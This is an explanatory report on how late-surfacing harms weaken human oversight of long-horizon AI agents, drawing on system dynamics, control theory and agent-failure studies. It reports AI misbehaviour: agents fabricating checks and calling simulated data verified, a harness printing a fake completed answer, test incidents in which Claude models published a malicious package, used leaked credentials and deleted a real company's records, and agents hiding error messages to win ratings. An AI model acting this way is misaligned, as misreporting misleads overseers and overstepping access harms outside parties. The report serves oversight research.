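# How delayed consequences degrade human oversight of long-horizon AI agents

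## What changes for an overseer when an agent's harms appear late?

An AI agent is a system in which a trained model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It edits a file or sends a message, reads the result, and chooses its next action. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes the agent (the policy that picks the next action) from the harness (the surrounding software that runs the loop, stores the memory and executes the tool calls).

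A long-horizon agent carries out a task through many dependent steps, over hours, days or longer, with little human input between them. The number of steps alone is a poor guide to what is at stake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in 22 minutes that changed the outside world only twice, by renaming an account and by sending a message to the wrong person. Failed attempts also inflate the count, so a job that needs twenty operations can take eighty. The dependence between steps matters more because its consequences emerge in later stages, as *Work Agents* (2026) notes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, measures the length of a task by the time it takes a human expert. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that, by this measure, the length of task that advanced agents can complete has doubled roughly every seven months, and about every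 four months for recent models.

An overseer is a person who rates, approves, checks, corrects or stops an agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that this is often the same person who requested the work and must now approve it along the way. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits before a run, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work, and reviewed the result afterwards. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so the interviews are better evidence of what practised users do than of what is typical. All of this oversight happens close to the time of the run, and a mistake can still reach the live software that customers use without anyone noticing.

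Overseers' judgements also feed into training. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, shifting towards actions that bring a higher numerical reward. For much useful work nobody can write the reward down as a formula, so developers ask people which of two outputs they prefer. Because human ratings are slow, costly and inconsistent (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human preferences and supply the reward in bulk. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version in which a "human overseer" compared pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds, taking three to five seconds per comparison on average. The ratings could reflect events after a clip ended only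 through the overseer's guesses about them.

### Ninety defects and no failures

Suppose a company has an agent maintain its billing software. Much of the agent's work is sound, but it also adds 3 hidden defects a day. Each defect passes the tests and first causes visible trouble 30 days later, when an invoice that depends on the faulty code falls due. These figures are invented and simplified to show the mechanism.

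System dynamics, the study of how quantities build up and affect one another over time, has terms for such cases. *A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) defines a delay as the lag of an output behind its input, a stock as a quantity that accumulates or drains, and a flow as movement into or out of a stock. Water in a bathtub is a stock, and the tap and drain are its flows. In the billing software, the stock is the latent defects, which are errors the agent has made whose effects have not yet surfaced. The agent adds 3 a day, and defects leave the stock as they surface, which begins only when the earliest are 30 days old. The surfacing lag is the time from a harmful step to when anyone could first observe its effect.

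The overseer sees no problems for a month. On day 31, the first three invoices go wrong, and she stops the agent that morning.

| End of day | Agent | Defects made so far | Still latent | Failures that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | running | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 30 | running | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 31 | stopped | 90 | 87 | 3 |
| 45 | stopped | 90 | 45 | 3 |
| 60 | stopped | 90 | 0 | 3 |
| 61 | stopped | 90 | 0 | 0 |

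When the first failure appears, 90 defects are already in place. Stopping the agent prevents new defects but doesn't remove the existing ones. Unless someone finds and repairs them first, they will cause 3 failures a day for 30 days, the same rate as if the agent had kept working.

The rule behind the 90 is short. Call the rate at which the agent makes defects *r* and the surfacing lag *τ*. At any moment, every defect older than *τ* has surfaced and every younger one has not. The latent defects are therefore the ones the agent made during the last *τ* days, and at a steady rate that comes to

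latent defects = *r* × *τ* = 3 per day × 30 days = 90.

Before day 30, the count is still rising and equals *r* times the days elapsed. When the lag varies between defects, the average lag replaces *τ* once inflow and outflow balance, a relation that Ford lists as Little's law. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) gives the same calculation for a retailer who wants 1,000 widgets a week from a supplier who takes six weeks to deliver. The retailer must keep 6,000 widgets on order.

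This formula does not include visible failures. The overseer would see a clean first month whether the agent introduced 3 defects a day, 30, or none. The agent's speed does affect the stock. If it works ten times as fast and makes the same number of errors per change, the invoices still fall due no sooner, so the stock climbs to 900.

An improving agent doesn't bring the stock down at once either. Suppose the rate drops from 3 a day to 2 after day 15, when the stock is 45. The stock keeps rising to 75 by day 30, because nothing drains from it before then, and then falls to 60 by day 45 and stays there. Sterman (2002) points out in *All models are wrong* that a stock can rise while its inflow falls. When he gave MIT graduate students the flows into and out of a simple bathtub, only 36 percent could correctly draw its water level.

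Detection delay is the time between the harmful step and the moment an overseer notices its effect. It equals the surfacing lag, which ends when the effect appears, plus the wait until someone checks. If the overseer reads the error reports once a week and the first failures arrive just after a reading, that wait is about seven days. By then the agent has made about 111 defects, and 21 of them are causing failures that nobody has seen.

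### Corrections that have not shown yet

Oversight is a feedback loop in which failures prompt a correction, the correction reduces the number of new defects, and failures fall after a lag. Sterman contrasts two everyday loops. Someone hammering a nail can hit it, look, and hit again until the head is flush, because the effect of each blow is visible at once. A diner who followed the same rule in a restaurant, ordering whenever still hungry, would order another dinner each time the waiter passed. The diner is ignoring the supply line, which is the set of orders or corrections already issued that have not yet taken effect.

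Suppose the billing overseer corrects the agent on day 31 instead of stopping it. She requires it to test every change against a simulated month of invoices. The new rule prevents all further defects, but failures from earlier changes continue at 3 a day until day 60. If she judges the rule by those failures, she may add a second on day 32 and a third on day 33, or drop the first on day 40 because it seems to have done nothing. This is delay neglect, which means acting as if effects were immediate, above all by ignoring the supply line. Sterman's evidence for it comes from players in a simulated inventory business who failed to account for orders they had already placed. Applying it to overseers of AI agents is an inference.

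Neither the stop nor the new rule fixes the 90 defects already there. Restoring last month's version of the software would remove them, but it would also remove a month of sound work, and it could not recall an email the agent had sent to a customer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns more generally that kill-switches and rollbacks might not work for agents, particularly where their actions are consequential and irreversible.

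### What delay neglect is not

Suppose that on day 31 the overseer gets the three visible failures repaired and leaves the agent running as before. Delay neglect would explain this, but so would several other causes, and they need different remedies.

The overseer might know about the other 87 defects and care less about them because their harm lies in the future. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) define intertemporal choices as decisions that trade off costs and benefits occurring at different times, and they stress the need to distinguish time preference from other influences on those decisions. The billing case shows why. Someone who discounts the future at 20 percent a year gives a loss 30 days away about 1.5 percent less weight than a loss today, and even at 100 percent a year the reduction is under 6 percent. Someone who overlooks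 the lag leaves out 87 of the 90 defects. Estimates of discount rates vary enormously between studies, so a very impatient overseer is possible, and ordinary impatience would matter a good deal over lags of many years, but it is an unlikely explanation when the lag is a month. Showing the number of latent defects would help an overseer who had forgotten about them, but an impatient overseer would already know it.

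In training as well, an overseer can miss late harms without discounting them. Christiano and colleagues left discounting out of their model of the rater, which amounts to treating the person as indifferent to when things happen within a clip. But the ratings still didn't reflect anything that happened after the clip ended.

An overseer may also miss harm because part of the agent's work is out of sight, a condition known as partial observability. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. A user who assumes that no error message means no error will prefer the run with the hidden error to the run with the visible one, and training on that preference rewards the hiding. The harm in this example is not delayed, because the installation has already failed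 and a complete log would expose it. With the billing agent, an overseer who had a complete log could read every line of code and would still have to work out what that code will do to an invoice in 30 days. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes actions that evaluators cannot see from consequences that they cannot foresee, and adds that an AI system's output can itself influence their forecasts.

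Partial observability can make deception advantageous to a system, but it is not itself deception. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji et al., 2025) defines deception by its effects, not by intention: the system sends a signal, the receiver forms a belief at odds with the system's own and acts reasonably on it, and the system stands to gain. Suppose the billing agent reports that all tests pass. If they did pass, and nothing in its record pointed to a fault, the report is not deceptive, however much harm the defects later cause. If the agent had found the fault and won a better rating by reporting a clean run, the report would fit the definition. When defects take longer to surface, a false report can go unchallenged for longer, but an honest report can leave the overseer just as unprepared.

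### Attribution, rewards and checks

Delay touches three of the overseer's tasks: attributing outcomes, setting rewards and timing checks.

When the invoices fail on day 31, the cause dates from day 1, but the change people remember best dates from day 30. Reverting that recent change does not reduce the next day's failures. The general problem is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action deserves the credit or blame for a later outcome. It is hard for training algorithms too. Chen and colleagues report in their survey of long-horizon agents that when a single reward arrives after dozens of actions, dividing it evenly among them credits and blames steps that did not cause the result.

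Foresight feedback is a rating the overseer gives on the day of the work, based on a forecast of its consequences. The overseer gives hindsight feedback after seeing the consequences or a simulation of them. Throughout the first month, the billing agent could receive excellent foresight ratings, and training on them would reinforce the habits that produced the defects along with those that produced the sound work. Waiting for the real consequences takes 30 days, during which a running agent adds another 90 defects. Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility, which they have not measured, that tired overseers approve plans quickly, developers count the approvals as success, and models learn to produce plans that are easy to approve.

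The last task concerns oversight cadence, meaning how often and when an overseer checks an agent's work. A search for failures at the end of day 29 finds none, although the billing software already contains 87 defects. Inspecting the code could in principle catch a defect on the day the agent writes it, if the reviewer recognises it. But the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had difficulty reviewing agent-generated code, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. That shortcut would miss every defect in the billing software, because the defective code passes its tests.

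## Which harms of AI agents surface late?

In the invented billing software case, every defect surfaced after exactly 30 days, but harms from real agents are less uniform. In the evidence from 2025 and 2026, harm arrives late in roughly four ways. Small errors can add up until they matter. Later steps can build on one early mistake. An action can change something outside the system, which restoring the agent's earlier state doesn't undo. Finally, the work can do what the user asked but cause problems later for whoever has to maintain it or live with it. Much of this harm was visible early to anyone who looked, so it helps to distinguish the surfacing lag from the detection delay.

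### Small losses over many edits

DELEGATE-52, a benchmark built by Microsoft researchers, tests what happens when a user lets a model make a series of changes to a document with little checking in between. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the method as a chain of transformations and inversions, in which the model changes a document and then has to undo the change. For instance, it might split a ledger into one file per spending category and then merge the files back together. A model that did both perfectly would return the original content, so the original serves as the answer key. The researchers score how closely the returned document matches the original, using software that extracts the meaning of each type of document and ignores differences in formatting or style. The next transformation starts from the returned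 document, including any errors in it.

Over 20 iterations, strong models lost roughly 19 to 34 percent of the documents' fidelity. The loss per iteration is much less alarming. If a document loses the same fraction *d* of its remaining fidelity each time, then

(1 − *d*)²⁰ = 0.81 gives *d* ≈ 1 percent, and (1 − *d*)²⁰ = 0.66 gives *d* ≈ 2 percent.

At those rates, a document would degrade by only 5 to 10 percent after five iterations. The steady rate is a simplification, because Microsoft describes the errors as sparse but consequential. A real document probably stays intact through several edits and then loses something important, so an overseer who spot-checks one edit could easily pick one without errors.

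Python code degraded far less, with an average loss of less than 1 percent. Models may handle code well because they have trained on so much of it, or because its strict structure leaves less room for unnoticed changes. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that long delegation damages some kinds of work faster than others.

The researchers call the benchmark a stress test and warn against reading it as a measure of how deployed products perform. They gave the models a simple harness that could run Python and handle files, but it did not eliminate the losses. Production systems can reduce these losses by adding verification loops and specialised tools. The score also does not measure whether the model completed the user's task or satisfied the user.

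The DELEGATE-52 benchmark exposes errors immediately by comparing the finished document with the original. In ordinary work, the user wants the document to change, so the finished version can't be checked this way, and a wrong figure in a ledger may go unnoticed until someone relies on it. DELEGATE-52 shows that such errors build up, but it can't show how long people take to notice them.

### Mistakes that later steps build on

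An error in an agent's plan or notes shapes what the agent does next, whereas errors in a document can add up without affecting one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces this process through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide up a task and exchange messages. For each run, the researchers looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of two public collections, that fault occurred at a median of 18 percent of the way through the run. In 42 percent of all 95 runs, the fault was a wrong decision that an agent made despite having adequate information. In another 26 percent, an agent fabricated something, such as a fact or a check it had never carried out.

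The study sorts the ways errors persist or spread into seven dynamics, and a single run can show several. The most common was contamination, in which the agent keeps a faulty piece of information and uses it again. It occurred in 74 of the 95 runs. A small mistake was enough to cause it in the 98-action run with the misdirected message, which took place in a simulated software company. The agent was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question, but it had given its own account that name. After messaging the wrong person, it treated the question as asked and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

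Cascade, the spread of an error from one part of a system into others, appeared in 23 runs. Typically, one agent recorded a false belief in its working notes and passed it on in a message to a second agent, which then acted on it. The action may look reasonable because the second agent received the false belief as fact.

Observability debt appeared in 44 runs. The name echoes technical debt, the extra work that a programming shortcut creates later, and suggests a backlog of things nobody checked or recorded, which makes the state of the task harder to establish as the run goes on. The other dynamics were repeated exposure to risk (38 runs), drift (36), exhaustion of the run's budget (18) and external impact, which did not occur in the sample.

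In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 32 of those, about a third of all failures, the evidence was already there when the fault entered, so the surfacing lag was essentially zero. The detection delay was still long because the agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs an agent had received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify results noted that a set of distances to gyms was "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

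Noticing a problem did not fix it either. In 34 runs it was followed by some response, usually a retry or a new plan, but no response fully removed the faulty information. A new plan typically changed the next action but still relied on the belief that had caused the problem. Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough to fix the problem in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions again.

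These numbers come from annotations by Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which followed a written protocol. The study reports no check of its labels by a second, human annotator. In the 88 runs where people had independently marked the decisive mistake, Claude placed the origin of the failure within one step of theirs 59 percent of the time. Where the two differed, Claude usually placed it earlier, often because the wrong assumption was already in the plan. More importantly, every run in the sample failed, so the study can describe how failures develop, but it does not estimate how often an early error leads to a late failure or how many errors agents repair along the way.

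### Effects that a rollback leaves in place

The absence of external impact in those 95 runs reflects the test environments. In 92 of them, no action touched a shared or third-party system. The agent in the simulated company did change such a system, but the study uses that case as an illustration and did not count it among the 95. Restoring that agent's memory would not have changed the account name back, so the next person to look up Alex Turner would have found the wrong account.

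A rollback can even repeat the damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes, citing earlier work, that an agent restored from a checkpoint can reissue actions that have already gone through, including payments. Conventional software guards against this by attaching a key to each request, so the receiving service can recognise and ignore duplicates. But an agent's model writes the request again, possibly in different words, so a key derived from the new version may not match the original key.

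Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests, which are the best-documented cases of harm to real outside systems. Claude was asked to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine and was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

In one incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target in its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Stopping either model would have prevented further attacks but could not have made the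 exposed data private again.

Here too, the transcripts recorded what the models were doing, step by step, from the start. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on July 30, 2026. The scan missed a set of transcripts that the company identified in August, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. That incident therefore went undetected for at least six months, and for nearly all of that time nobody had examined the transcript.

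The incidents are serious but poor evidence of how often such harm occurs. They all came from tests built by the same outside partner, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, it found no other case of similar or worse severity.

### Costs left to maintainers and users

An agent can also finish a job correctly and still make more work for someone else later. Code that works today may be hard to understand or change next year, and testing whether it works won't reveal that. The fidelity score for Python in DELEGATE-52 doesn't measure this either, because a program can keep its meaning through 20 edits and still be hard to maintain.

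The most direct longitudinal evidence concerns Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller, Agarwal et al., 2025) compared 807 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the adopters over the same period. This removes trends that affect all projects, such as a general rise in the amount of code people write. The result is the effect of adoption only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

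In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis software, which inspects code for likely problems without running it, rose by about 30 percent and code complexity rose by about 41 percent, and these increases lasted longer. In a further statistical analysis, the accumulated warnings and complexity predicted slower development later. A manager who judged the tool by its first month would have seen nearly all of the benefit but little of the harm.

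The analogy with the billing software is fairly close, since each hasty change adds complexity and only deliberate cleanup reduces it. But the study did not follow individual pieces of AI-written code until they failed. It identified adopters from Cursor's configuration files in their repositories, which show that somebody on a project used the tool but not which lines it wrote. Some of the extra warnings may be due to there being more code. The models behind Cursor have also improved greatly since those projects adopted it, and newer ones might add less complexity or be better at removing it. The result is good evidence that early speed can hide lasting harm, but weaker evidence of how large that harm is with today's agents.

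Harm to users can also surface late, for example when someone rates advice highly, then follows it and it turns out badly.

### Failures that show at once

Many agent failures surface immediately. Of the 95 failed runs, 23 ended without an answer because the agents had stalled, run out of budget or been cut off, and a user who receives no answer can tell that something is wrong without investigating. Outside the laboratory, sudden damage can reveal an agent that nobody was watching. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's own account of its safety failures, describes an agent that an Anthropic employee ran unmonitored on a computing cluster with sensitive resources. The agent deleted several other jobs, apparently by accident, and the deletion led staff to discover it and shut it down.

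The software that runs an agent can hide even an obvious failure, such as a crash. In one part of the public collection behind the trajectory study, 26 of 58 runs crashed when a content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the harness still printed a final answer that no agent had produced, so a person reading the output would have seen what looked like a completed task.

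Checks can also expose a late failure earlier. For each of the 95 runs, annotators judged which controls could have observed the fault and reached the affected part of the system. Tests met both conditions in 20 runs, and checking the agent's beliefs against its actual environment met them in 41. These are estimates from the logs, since nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. In the Cursor projects, static analysis could flag a complicated function on the day a programmer committed it, months before anyone had to modify it. An overseer can't tell from the flag how much trouble the function will eventually cause, but can act on it early.

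A test reveals early only the failures its author thought to look for. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that a substantial share of the reported successes on SWE-bench, a widely used set of real programming problems, came from weak tests or from solutions that had leaked into the training data. In those cases the check ran on time, but its result was misleading. Tests also can't undo an action that has already reached an outside system, although a test run beforehand in an isolated copy might prevent it.

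### How long the measured lags are

The most detailed measurements of delay are in steps. For the 88 runs from the larger collection, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a median of 5.5 steps, or 67 percent of the run, between the original fault and the failure. The mean was 17.9 steps and the longest delay was 126, so a few errors took many more steps than the rest to cause a failure. Fabricated facts led to failure after a median of 5 steps, compared with 8.5 for observations that an agent had misread or dropped. The study also cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

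These distances overstate the surfacing lag as defined here, because the researchers counted steps until the agents delivered the faulty final answer or the run ended. By then, the log had often contained contrary evidence for some time. Steps also don't convert into hours, because one step may be a quick search and another a long computation.

Measurements in calendar time are scarcer, and each describes something slightly different. The six months or more in Anthropic's January case is a detection delay. Cursor's speed advantage faded after two months, but that figure describes whole projects and gives little indication of when any particular defect caused trouble. DELEGATE-52 counts iterations and involves no user who might notice an error. None of this work measures the distribution of times before harms surface when agents are in everyday use, so we can't tell whether the 30 days in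 the billing example is typical.

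## How much does delay cost an overseer who makes no mistakes?

When harm surfaces late, some of the loss would occur even if the overseer read every report correctly and reacted the same day. Estimating this loss first avoids blaming people for what nobody could have prevented. Control theory provides an estimate for steering a quantity back to its target, and simulated learners provide one for finding out from late results which policy works best. Neither body of work deals with AI agents, so applying it to their overseers is an inference.

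### Steering by old reports

Suppose an agent decides on customer refunds, and the overseer can make it stricter or more lenient by adjusting a setting. The setting is 100 points too lenient, but evidence of this arrives only 10 days after each decision, through audits and disputes. Every day she tightens the setting by a fixed fraction of the error in that day's reports. The standard equation for this kind of delayed correction is

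d*x*/d*t* = −*k* × *x*(*t* − *τ*).

Here *x* is the deviation from the right setting, positive when the agent is too lenient and negative when it is too strict, and d*x*/d*t* is how fast the deviation changes at time *t*. The lag *τ* is 10 days, so *x*(*t* − *τ*) is the deviation 10 days ago, which is what today's reports describe. The strength of the correction is *k*; if it is 0.1 per day, the overseer adjusts the setting each day by a tenth of the reported deviation. The minus sign means that her correction is in the opposite direction to the reported deviation. *Control Theory Tutorial* (Frank, 2018) shows that the equation is the same whether the information arrives late or the correction takes effect late, as long as the right setting does not change.

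What happens next depends on the product *kτ*. To see why, try a solution of the form e^(*λt*), which shrinks smoothly if *λ* is a negative number. Substituting it into the equation and writing *z* for *λτ* gives

*z* e^*z* = −*kτ*.

For ordinary (real) values of *z*, the left side never falls below −1/e, which it reaches at *z* = −1. A smooth return to the target is therefore possible only if *kτ* is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions* (2014) derives this limit from a graph of the same function and notes that it also appears in how flies and beetles pursue a target. Above 1/e, the deviation overshoots, but the swings die down if *kτ* is below π/2, or about 1.57. Above π/2, each swing is larger than the last. *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation Analysis of the Delay Logistic Equation* (2012) finds the same boundaries for a model of population growth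 with a delay.

With a lag of 10 days, the limits on *k* are about 0.037 and 0.157 per day. The table shows the refund setting from the day of the first report onward. The last column adds up the size of the deviation over time, including the 10 days before that report, so one day at 100 points off adds 100.

| *k* per day | Day 10 | Day 20 | Day 30 | Day 40 | Day 50 | Day 60 | Total deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
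| 0.01 | 90 | 81 | 72 | 64 | 58 | 51 | 10,000 |
| 0.037 | 63 | 33 | 16 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2,700 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 13 | −2 | −4 | −2 | −1 | 2,200 |
| 0.10 | 0 | −50 | −17 | 21 | 16 | −6 | 2,900 |
| 0.20 | −100 | −100 | 167 | 100 | −260 | −78 | grows without limit |

At *k* = 0.10, the setting is exactly right on day 10. But that day's reports still show an agent 100 points too lenient, because they describe the agent as it was on day 0. The overseer therefore keeps tightening for another 10 days and makes the agent 50 points too strict. At *k* = 0.05, she takes longer to reach the target but barely overshoots, and the total deviation is smaller. The gentlest correction, *k* = 0.01, is too slow and leaves about half the error after two months.

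Frank also shows that stronger corrections become unstable at shorter lags. So if the reports took 5 days instead of 10, both limits on *k* would double. The agent would also spend half as long at the wrong setting before anyone could know it was wrong.

### The part that prediction can recover

The overseer in the table follows her rule without error, but the rule ignores the supply line, which here means the tightening that the reports don't yet reflect. If she kept a record of that tightening, she could adjust the reported deviation for it and work out the current setting. She would then remove all 100 points on the day of the first report and stop. Her total would be 1,000, from 100 points on each of the 10 days before that report.

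That loss of 1,000 comes from the delay itself, and only earlier information could reduce it. Like the 90 latent defects in the billing software, it is a rate multiplied by a lag. The best smooth correction in the table loses about 2.7 times as much because its rule doesn't account for the corrections it has already made. Delay is therefore not the only cause of swings and overshoot in a delayed system, and a better rule could have prevented many of them.

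Engineers build this kind of memory into a device called a Smith predictor, which uses a model of the system to estimate what the late measurements will show. *Analysis and controller-design of time-delay systems using TDS-CONTROL. A tutorial and manual* (2023) shows that, for stable systems, the response is the same as it would be without feedback delay, except that it arrives *τ* later. The delay therefore no longer threatens stability.

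The predictor needs the right lag, and the manual treats a mismatch as a separate stability problem. Suppose the refund reports are 20 days old, but the overseer believes they are 10 days old and adds only her last 10 days of changes. Solving the equation shows that her corrections start to produce growing swings once *k* exceeds about 0.47. If she had no record of her changes, the limit for a 20-day lag would be about 0.079. So even an estimate of half the true lag helps a great deal, although it makes very forceful correction risky again.

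Real lags also vary, and if the lag or the strength of correction changes over time, π/2 is no longer a safe limit. *Stability and oscillation of linear delay differential equations* (Stavroulakis and Braverman, 2020) reviews and extends a stricter condition. In its simplest form, the deviation is certain to die away if the longest lag times the strongest correction stays below 3/2. For a constant 10-day lag, this lowers the limit on *k* only slightly, from 0.157 to 0.15. But if reports usually take 10 days and occasionally take 30, the guarantee holds only for *k* below 0.05. An overseer who chooses *k* based on the typical lag could set it well above that limit.

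Smooth performance also doesn't show how close a system is to its limit. In *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues flew small four-propeller drones with increasingly damaged blades. Their autonomous drone consistently lost control at about 30 percent damage and occasionally at 15 percent in demanding flights, yet at 10 percent it followed nearly the same path as an undamaged one. As damage increased, each measurement of rotor speed became more similar to the one before it, a sign that a system is recovering more slowly from small disturbances. Across 247 flights, this similarity rose clearly at 15 percent damage and only slightly at 10 percent. It doesn't show how far away the limit is or what is causing the trouble, and measuring a change requires a record of normal behaviour for comparison.

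Filters that remove vibration and noise from the drones' sensor readings also add delay, which can itself destabilise a drone. Similarly, an overseer who waits for a week of reports will react less to chance variation, but she will be acting on older information.

### Learning which policy works

So far the overseer has known which way to correct the agent. Often she doesn't, and has to learn from outcomes whether, say, letting an agent spend a day writing tests is worth the lost output. Such a policy looks bad at first because the output is lost before the tests help. An overseer who judges it by early results, however consistently, will drop it and never see the benefits.

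*Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* (Rahmandad, 2008) simulates organisations that choose action 0, 1 or 2 in each period. The payoff depends on the current action and the actions in the previous *K* periods. In the main version, the best policy is to choose action 0 for *K* periods, earning nothing, and then action 2 once, earning 1. The organisation isn't told this. It estimates the value of each action after each possible recent history, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After each period, it revises its estimate for the action it took, using the payoff it just received and the estimated value of the best action now available. The estimates for earlier steps can therefore come to reflect a late payoff, but only after many repetitions.

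The organisation doesn't misjudge the delay, because it tracks histories that cover exactly the *K* periods that matter. *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* gives two reasons why it still struggles. First, the number of situations to learn about grows exponentially with the delay. With three actions, there are 3^(*K*+1) combinations of history and next action, or 9 when *K* is 1 and 2,187 when *K* is 6. Second, the early steps of a good policy have low estimated values until the organisation has completed the whole sequence several times, so it tends to abandon them too soon.

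Rahmandad tuned the learning parameters separately for each delay to give the organisations a fair chance. The average time to settle on a policy still rose from 64 periods at a delay of one to 9,065 at a delay of six, nearly tripling with each added period of delay. The share that settled on the best policy fell from 76 percent to about 1 percent. Most of the others settled into a repeating cycle that had happened to produce good results early. In 10 randomly chosen runs with a delay of four, every organisation had adopted such a cycle, and only one had found the best cycle.

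The share of organisations reaching the optimum overstates the damage from delay. In a separate test at a delay of four, organisations that started with the correct values followed the best policy only about 12 percent of the time, no more than those that started with random values, because all of them kept making occasional random choices. Starting with the correct values still cut the time to settle from about 1,800 periods to 343. When Rahmandad instead had the organisations explore for the first 60 percent of the run and then stick closely to what they had learned, 84 percent found the best policy even at a delay of six. But that run lasted 24,000 periods, which would take almost 66 years for an overseer who made one such choice a day.

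### Assuming the wrong delay

Misjudging a delay causes a different kind of harm. *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2009) uses a much easier task, in which a decision-maker divides a fixed resource among three activities. For example, a plant manager splits workers' time between production, which has immediate benefits, and maintenance and process improvement, whose benefits come later. There is one best split, and every step towards it raises the payoff, so a learner can't get stuck at an inferior local optimum.

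They compared four ways of learning. The simplest repeats whatever has coincided with high payoffs. Another tries small random changes and keeps those that help. A third uses the correlation between each activity and the payoff. The most sophisticated starts with the mathematical form of the payoff and estimates its parameters by regression. *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, an earlier conference version of the study, reports that with no delay, all four came within about 6 percent of the best payoff, on average, after 240 periods. A random split among the activities that the manager never changes earns 74.5 percent of the best payoff.

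The researchers then delayed the effect of the most important activity by up to 16 periods, while the learners still assumed it was immediate. As the delay grew, all four fell below the 74.5 percent that a random split would have achieved. Many also stopped exploring because they concluded that they had found the best split. The plant manager's case shows how this happens. He expects process improvement to pay off in three months, but it takes a year. After three months, output is still down because workers have spent time on improvement instead of production. He cuts the programme, and output rises. He wrongly concludes that improvement doesn't work, and his later results give him no reason to suspect that the delay misled him.

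A further 3,000 simulations, which varied the true and the assumed delay independently, come closest to separating the effect of delay from the effect of misjudging it. On average, each period of error in the assumed delay lowered the final payoff by 2.6 percentage points for the regression learner and by 0.7 for the simplest learner. With that error held constant, a longer delay clearly reduced the final payoff only for the correlation learner, by about 1.7 points per period. Results varied widely around these averages, and the fitted relationships explain less than a third of the variation. Still, in a simple task most of the loss came from misjudging the delay, and knowing more about the payoff did not protect against that.

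A learner who estimates the delay correctly can still be slightly behind. If results take three periods to arrive, they show which change would have helped three periods ago, and the learner has moved on since then. The effect was small enough in this task that all four learners reliably found the best split when they had the delay right, according to the 2009 paper. Rahmandad's organisations also had the delay right, but they mostly failed because their payoff depended on a whole sequence of actions. How much an error-free overseer loses therefore depends heavily on whether outcomes can be traced to single decisions or only to combinations of them. A long-horizon agent's steps depend on one another, so they look more like the second case.

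The simulated learners in *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems* searched a maze for a reward that they saw only at the end, with correct hints about what to do at some points. They did better with enough hints, but with only a few they could do worse than with none, because they overvalued moves that led to a hint and neglected more direct routes. They avoided this problem when they waited to use the hints until they had some experience of their own. In an experiment with a simulated service firm, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* found that longer delays also drew people to strategies that brought quick returns but were far from the best one.

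### What the models leave out

The refund equation assumes that being too strict is as bad as being too lenient, and that any deviation can be reversed. Neither assumption holds when an agent deletes records or sends money to the wrong account. In those cases a gentle correction is the wrong response, and stopping the agent at once may be worth the lost work even on weak evidence. The case for moderate correction applies to settings that an overseer adjusts repeatedly and can change back.

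The simulated learners learned only from payoffs and, in the maze, a few hints. An overseer can read an agent's log, ask an engineer why an invoice failed, or test a change on a copy of the system, and any of these may reveal a fault long before its consequences arrive. The thousands of periods in Rahmandad's results are therefore not an estimate of how long a person would need. More frequent checks can also shorten the detection delay.

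However, most of the simulations kept the task fixed, while companies replace the models behind their agents every few months. In one experiment, Rahmandad changed the payoffs halfway through. The simulated organisations then did worse than before the change because their old estimates favoured actions whose payoffs had fallen, and returning to their initial level of exploration didn't help.

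## How well do people control systems that respond late?

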